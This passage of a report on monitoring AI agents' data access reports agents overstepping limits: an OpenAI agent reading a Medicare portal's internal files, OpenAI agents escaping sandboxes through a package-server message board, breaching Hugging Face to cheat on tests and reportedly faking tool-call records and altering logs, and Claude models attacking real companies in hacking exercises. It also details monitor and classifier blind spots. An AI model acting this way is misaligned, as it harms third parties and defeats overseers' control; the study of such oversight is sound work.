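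All of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the team set them up never to refuse. Current agents may decline more of these requests, so the number of violations without a monitor is weak evidence of how they would behave. The rules don't depend on the model, but the notes might, because C-Trace recognises data types by matching patterns in text, and an agent that paraphrases well could disclose a fact without matching any pattern. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

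Fixed rules are much faster than model-based checks. C-Trace added a median of 1.8 millionths of a second per event, so an organisation could run it on every tool call and keep the slower model-based checks for messages sent to outside recipients.

### A million tool calls

Violations were common in all of these tests. Nearly half of the unprotected tasks in AgentPrivArena leaked data, and presumably a far smaller share would in an ordinary office. When violations are rarer, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms are false, as an illustrative example shows.

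Suppose that an organisation's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls in a month, and 100 of them are violations. A monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. It raises 90 true alarms and

$$0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 10{,}000$$

false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In a benchmark of 1,000 calls where half are violations, the same monitor would raise 450 true alarms and 5 false ones. Its alarms would be right 99% of the time in the test and 0.9% of the time in the office, with no change in the monitor itself.

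| Violations caught | Harmless calls wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

When violations are rare, catching all of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms raises it greatly. Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which is about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems. For the same reason, Pramod and colleagues report how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate, and avoid measures that change with the share of harmful cases in the test.

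*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem in a test of a leak detector on episodes staged to produce leaks. Of the calls the detector flagged, 24% were real leaks. Its threshold allowed for flagging about 5% of harmless calls, but 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, so halting the agent at every flag would have interrupted most episodes.

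People would struggle to keep reviewing every alarm. At two minutes each, reviewing the 10,089 alarms in the example would take 336 hours, or 42 working days, and would find 90 violations. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes how people responded to such a workload when monitoring health data rather than AI agents. Reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day gave up on them and inspected whatever their intuition suggested, such as a topic from the news, and they missed important events.

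Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue would affect an agent's safety, using 125 actions such as deleting files or installing software. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each review beyond this limit lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With the limit set at 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones.

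These numbers depend on assumptions about fatigue that Turan did not test on people, and the dangerous actions were unusually hard to recognise. It is still plausible that, past some point, an extra referral uses up attention needed for a more serious case.

An organisation could take people out of the loop and let the monitor block calls automatically. This avoids the queue and acts before the data leaves, but it turns each false alarm into a refused action. If a task takes 20 calls and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, then

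$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless tasks run into at least one refusal. AgentPrivAudit's option to abstract a detail is useful here, because a mistaken alarm may then cost only some precision in a message.

The alarms could also go to a second monitor before any person sees them. If the second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which one person could review in a day. But two models that read the same text will often misjudge the same messages, so the actual reduction in review work would be smaller. A fixed rule and a model probably share fewer mistakes than two models do.

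The organisation learns nothing from this about the 10 violations that raised no alarm. They are among some 990,000 unflagged calls, and a reviewer who checked 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none of the violations. To estimate what share of violations its monitor misses, the organisation would have to plant some of its own, and the estimate would hold only for the kinds its staff had thought to plant.

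## Field measurements and surveys

Measurements from systems in ordinary use are scarcer than experiments, and many come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. These measurements cover two controls fairly well: the rules that websites set for AI crawlers, and the prompts that ask people to approve a coding agent's actions. For many other controls, the evidence is mostly what organisations say about themselves in surveys.

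### Robots.txt and web crawlers

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Most websites use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The format dates from 1994 and became an internet standard in 2022, but *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, points out that it provides no enforcement at the server. A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page unless the site refuses its requests, usually with the error code 403. Blocking requests at the server is a built-in constraint, while robots.txt is much like an instruction-level limit, except that the instructions go to software somebody else runs.

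TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content for publishers, reports how often AI bots fetch pages that robots.txt disallows. It counts every such request as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. ChatGPT-User, listed in the table, is the bot that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | Share of all AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
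| Second quarter of 2025 | Share of all AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Share of all AI bot scrapes that bypassed an explicit rule | 30% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Share of ChatGPT-User's scrapes that took content from sites that had blocked it | 42% |
| First half of 2026 | Share of identified page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites | about 15% |

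The first two figures come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, the next two from Digiday, and the last from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. For the first half of 2026, TollBit analysed bots from 40 scraping vendors across 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

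The rise from 3.3% to 30% may reflect stricter rules rather than less obedient bots, because a bot can only bypass a rule that exists. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over the web. If sites raise the share of pages they disallow from 5% to 30%, the bot's bypass rate also rises from 5% to 30%, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Sites do change their rules quickly. According to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, which tabulates data from the network company Cloudflare, the share of robots.txt files that disallow OpenAI's training crawler rose from 12.8% to 21.5% between 5 October and 30 November 2026.

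PPC Land notes that a newer bot may have few recorded bypasses only because few sites have named it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. The 15% figure for 2026 and the earlier 30% figure measure different things, so the lower number does not show an improvement.

Researchers can avoid these problems by running their own websites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that compliance with robots.txt differed widely between types of bot. Seven crawlers that visited their sites obeyed the file, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple. Bytespider fetched it but did not obey it. The fetchers built into ChatGPT's and Meta's assistants obeyed it when the team prompted them to visit a site. Of 23 crawlers that served third-party assistants, only one read the file and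 obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

Two years later, ChatGPT's fetcher behaved differently. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services questions about pages on two sites of their own between September and November 2026. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the team could not attribute any request for it to xAI's fetcher. Both sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment could not show which fetchers would obey a ban, though a fetcher that doesn't read robots.txt has no obvious way to follow it.

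This change matches one in company policy. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt. OpenAI now says that the rules may not apply because a user initiates each visit. Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic said in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect the file. All four companies fetch pages at users' request, so the difference in compliance comes mostly from the operator's decision.

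### Agents that choose their own sources

The operator of a conventional crawler can decide in advance which sites to visit and whether to obey their rules, but an agent picks its sources during the task. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that one question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. The user will rarely know which sites the agent visited, let alone their rules.

If a fetching tool that complies with robots.txt refuses to load a page, an agent might open the page in a browser, download it from the command line or look for a copy elsewhere. These log studies do not measure how often this happens, but the concern is realistic because Yang and colleagues found that models turned to broader tools more often after narrow ones failed. An operator that wants its agent to respect robots.txt would need to apply the rule to every tool that can reach the web.

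Websites have trouble recognising some of these visitors. TollBit reports that AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, appear in a site's logs as the ordinary Chrome browser. xAI's fetcher also presents itself as a browser. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting providers, where one would expect a company's servers to be. TollBit's compliance rates cover bots it can identify, so they may be a poor guide to agents that browse like people.

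A server can block AI bots whatever their operator's policy is, and this is becoming more common. SEOmator reports that 13.0% of AI bot requests received a 403 refusal in November 2026, up from 5.9% in January. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with adverts on domains that newly join its network. Its *Your site, your rules* defines agents to include both chat fetchers and models that drive a browser. But a server can only apply this rule to visitors it recognises. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which browsing agents could be told apart by their behaviour, but challenges designed to keep bots out did not reliably stop them.

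PPC Land reports that, according to researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Websites have even less control over what happens after the page is fetched. A site can use a setting called Cache-Control to limit how long others reuse a copy, or to ask them not to store one. Chen and colleagues tried 19 versions of this setting, and none changed the behaviour of OpenAI's or xAI's service. Anthropic's service began refetching pages marked "no-store" in mid-October 2026, but still reused copies of pages marked "private". All three services answered one customer's question with a page they had fetched for another customer.

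When the team updated a page, OpenAI's service could give the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving the old one for a day or more. Someone who removes personal details from a web page therefore can't assume that AI assistants will immediately stop repeating them. The site's log records the original fetch but none of the later uses, so the site's owner can't use it to check whether the assistants have stopped.

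### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files, run commands and send data from a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for the user's approval before it edits a file or runs most commands. This is runtime monitoring with a person making the decision. The obvious risk is approval fatigue, where people who face too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

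Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not show carelessness, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy software design.

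Anthropic got better evidence by planting violations. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

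Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic permission classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. So in this study, having people review the commands the classifier allowed would have stopped very few more.

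The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers might take more care with a real project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what. Even if developers caught twice as many dangerous commands, most would still get through. This makes some of the laboratory results look optimistic. The tests of Prudentia and Flowsh counted approvals from a reviewer who made no mistakes. Turan's simulated reviewer got tired but never fell below 20% reliability, while Anthropic's testers started their sessions below that level.

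Developers also avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. An organisation could officially require manual approval and still have many agents running without it.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts by restricting an agent to certain folders and websites. The agent then needs permission only to go outside those limits. The operating system enforces them, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

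Fewer prompts should help people stay alert, but the tester study suggests the benefit is limited, since people missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The sandbox probably protects data more by preventing transfers than by improving people's judgement. The 84% figure does not measure that protection. An agent in a sandbox could still send confidential data to an approved website.

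### The permission classifier

Anthropic's other solution is auto mode, which sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. Reading files, searching them and editing those inside the project need no check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons more carefully and can overrule it.

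The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent to influence the classifier's decisions, or for a planted instruction to reach the classifier. But the classifier may lack information about the contents of a file the agent tries to send.

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version.

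| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to autonomous data use, because those cases came from agents overreaching in real sessions without an attacker. It is also the least precise, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

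In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's history. The classifier treats the request as permission to do this, although the user never mentioned it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

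At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if errors are independent. Auto mode makes this tolerable by letting the agent try another approach and turning to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This solves much of the alarm queue problem, but an agent could still open every file it has access to without the classifier checking any of those reads.

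### A company testing its own product

Anthropic has a commercial interest in good results for auto mode. It published the tester study in a post announcing the feature as the default, and the same post reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. But the company also published the 17% miss rate and warned against using auto mode to replace careful human review of critical systems. Outsiders can't check the approval rates, because only Anthropic has the logs.

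Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose their own and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The figures are also limited because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

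Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission were not. The miss rate was 81% over 128 scenarios, far above Anthropic's 17%. One reason was that agents could make risky changes by editing project files, which auto mode does not check. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, since the researchers chose hard cases. The result shows that a published error rate depends heavily on who selects the cases, and that a monitor's coverage can matter more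 than its accuracy.

### What organisations say about their controls

Most organisations do not publish measurements like these, so surveys are the main source on what they have installed. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It found that 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Three-quarters had seen an AI-related security problem, or a warning of one, during the previous year. About a quarter said an agent had accessed data it should not have. The sponsor, Illumio, sells security products, so it benefits if readers conclude that their controls are inadequate.

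In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Other surveys have found similar gaps between general statements of confidence and answers to more specific questions.

| Survey | General answer | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio, 1,100 respondents | 84% have visibility into AI access to data and systems | 49% can audit every agent action |
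| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% are highly confident in their visibility into agents | 82% found previously unknown agents in the past year |
| EMA, 202 respondents | 94% are confident that their agents do not have too much access | 33% give agents least-privilege access |

The second row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the third from TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. If the same people answered both questions in the Illumio survey, at least 35% of them (84 − 49) claimed visibility but could not audit every action. On the same assumption, at least 61% of respondents in the EMA survey (94 − 33) were confident about their agents' access but did not apply least privilege.

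The Cloud Security Alliance result is harder to interpret, because finding unknown agents may mean that the organisation had been failing to notice them or that its new search tools worked. An earlier survey, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*, found that 52% of companies could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. That is close to Illumio's 49%, but the questions and respondents differed, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

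The Illumio survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. The least common choice was defining what an agent may do, chosen by about a quarter, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most common choices, along with outside containment and human oversight. In the laboratory, by contrast, limits enforced outside the model prevented far more leaks than instructions did.

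Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, says it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes." His explanation seems plausible and fits the finding in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* that only 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts.

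Even when an organisation has a control, it may not prevent much. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 38% of respondents require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. The 38% includes any organisation that requires approval, whether its reviewers read every request or, like Anthropic's testers, approve six out of seven dangerous commands.

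Reported incidents are a poor measure of effectiveness, because better monitoring can make an organisation look worse. Suppose AI agents at two firms each open 100 files without permission. One firm audits its logs and finds 60 cases, while the other keeps few logs and finds none. The second firm would look safer in a survey. Comparing firms with and without a control has a similar problem, because an earlier breach may have led a firm to buy the control.

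Surveys are more useful for showing how slowly organisations think they respond. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an incident takes five hours or longer. They could only describe incidents they had detected, so the true delays may be longer. An agent can send a file in seconds, so a response this slow will rarely prevent the first disclosure.

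Slow oversight can also lead teams to use AI without the overseers' knowledge. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that the cloud provider AWS held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still used review procedures designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it.

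## Incident reports: when AI systems took data they were not given

Incident reports contain dates, so readers can measure the detection delay and often see what caused it, whereas survey respondents can only estimate how slowly their organisations react. An agent's every step can sit in a log for months before anyone with the power to act recognises a violation. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published dated accounts of agents that reached other organisations' data during internal training and tests. This section compares those incidents with a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary office product.

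### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI research agent tasked with researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Anyone can use this site without logging in. Visitors choose a medical service, period and region, and receive counts and percentages but no individual records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

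The constraint in this case was part of the website, which was supposed to give the public finished reports but not access to its internal files, and the agent got round it. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

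OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. While a forensic investigation was still under way, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November give the most precise dates. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and uses Canberra time.

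| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the non-public files | 19 June, about 4–5am | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

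News reports usually say that the agent accessed the files on 18 June and that notification came 84 days later. That count combines the US date of the access with the Australian date of the email, 10 September. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. Some reports say the incident was discovered on 11 August, which is compatible with the documents because 12 August in Canberra overlaps with 11 August in California. The documents show only that OpenAI had written up the incident by then, so somebody may have noticed it earlier.

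The two long delays had different causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had a record of what the agent had done but had not recognised the violation. Its security team found the incident during a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but did not tell the website's owner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have given notice with partial information.

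Eighty-three days had already passed when OpenAI sent the notice. It went to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it on a Friday afternoon and began verifying the claim on Monday. Sending it to a better recipient might have saved a few days, which is little compared with the earlier delay.

An earlier warning could have led to an earlier fix. The vulnerability still existed on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too. The Australian agency learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, and Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

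That dependence makes the quality of the company's disclosure important. When the story became public in late September, Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public statement mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names but did not mention any files being written, and Novaknown reasonably treated the allegation as the least supported part of the story. But two weeks before that statement, OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file in a private email, which journalists later obtained. The public statement was therefore less complete than the email. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

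Of the three research incidents, this one is the closest to everyday autonomous data use. The agent was working on an ordinary research question, and nobody had asked it to test a website's security. When one source denied it access, it moved on to another and gained more access than the public had. Yang and colleagues saw a much milder version of this pattern in simulated tasks, where models turned to broader tools after narrow ones failed.

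### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for test answers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant many of its training and test environments to be offline, and had not allowed agents in them to communicate with one another. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could fetch software only through an internal package server.

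In its technical report, OpenAI traced the problem to tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to get out of its sandbox, leaving a file on the package server in the process. Four days later, another agent wrote a note on the server asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

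The break-in began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Stuck agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They found users' credentials already exposed on the internet and used them, together with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, to break in.

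Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

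OpenAI had several chances to notice before then. The table separates what its staff and software picked up from what people did about it.

| Date | What OpenAI picked up | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was |
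| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, an alert led responders to find that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and made repairs; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
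| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts on the package server | Staff investigated and stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

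Fifty-four days passed between the first internet access and the alert of 19 July. More sensors would not obviously have shortened this, because a team had seen the behaviour at the start and two alerts had correctly pointed to it since. The people who could have acted on this information did not have it, or did not see what it implied. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders handling the next alert did not grasp that it existed or what it meant.

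The June alert did not stop the run, and OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff on call. One likely difficulty is that models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so responders would expect alerts about attack-like behaviour even in a normal run. In the illustrative office with a million tool calls, most alarms were false, whereas here they were real but looked like part of the exercise. A monitor in such an environment would need to identify which machines the agent may attack and treat contact with any other machine as serious.

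Even the alert of 19 July did not reveal the Hugging Face breach, because it concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems and nobody saw a connection at first. The companies found the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had turned up in its own investigation. Neither company could have established what happened so quickly from its own logs alone. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and made its involvement public on 21 July. Once it understood what had happened, it gave notice far faster than it did in the Medicare case, but the circumstances were different because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit.

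OpenAI had monitors that might have done better, but it did not run them on the tests involved. Before the incident, it was already using models to read the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of many of its agents. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. One wrote of "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and called this arguably unauthorised. The estimate still deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

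The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Staff will also pause some harmless runs under the new rule.

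The agents' own judgement provided little protection. Some refused to take part, and one noted that what others on the board were doing was clearly unethical, but this did not stop the rest. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, but then took a fellow agent's message to go ahead as permission. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that investigators had also found agents faking records of tool calls and trying to alter logs, and that not one agent had alerted a human. A monitor is much less useful if agents can change the records it reads, so the logs need the same kind of protection as the data.

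### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Out of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access, it found six, forming three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

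All of them came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company knew that there was no technical limit preventing the models from reaching outside systems.

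The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target in its exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model could not reach the simulated target, found the real site and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

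Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had never targeted when it published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took a system date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged.

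An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one, and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without prompting. Stopping was the desired behaviour, though it came after the break-in. Anthropic points out that this was the most recent of the three models, but that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models met different situations, and the last one may simply have had a clearer clue that its target was real.

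Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems right about the missing constraint, because an instruction-level limit normally tells the model to stay within bounds, whereas this prompt gave it false information about where the bounds were. The model then had to weigh each sign that a system was real against an explicit statement that it could not be. The explanation works less well for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and carried on, and Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour.

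The incidents took little effort to find once Anthropic looked for them. The earliest took place in April, so the transcripts had contained evidence for roughly three months when the review began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day when it saw signs of trouble, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything.

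What does the figure of six runs in 141,006 mean? It works out at about one in 23,500:

$$\frac{6}{141{,}006} \approx 0.004\%.$$

This is the share of reviewed test runs in which Anthropic found unauthorised access, and applying it to agents in general would be a mistake. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, with the same unlucky company name, so the runs are not independent. The rate mostly reflects how many exercises happened to combine an open connection with a target that pointed to a real system.

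The denominator also depends on what the company decides to search. Anthropic later extended its review to 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold because the second review covered far more material and found only one more incident, not because the models became that much safer.

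All four incidents occurred in environments built by the same outside partner, so a single mistake about a network connection affected several exercises and models. Checking that connection before the tests began could have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic lists this check and real-time log monitoring among the measures that were missing.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The research incidents involved unreleased models, unusual tests or both. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary office assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and documents, had a more mundane failure. As a built-in constraint, organisations can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label.

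On 18 February 2026, the technology news site BleepingComputer reported that Copilot's chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this. Microsoft had detected the problem on 21 January. A code error allowed Copilot to pick up these emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many customers were affected.

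The labels and policies were correct, but the software did not apply them everywhere. In theory, these constraints need a check on every path to the data. An administrator would have had trouble noticing the gap, because a check that never runs refuses nothing and leaves no entry in the log of refusals. An organisation could have exposed the gap with a simple test, by putting a labelled dummy email in each folder, asking Copilot about it, and repeating this after every update. This applies the idea of planted violations to a constraint instead of a monitor.

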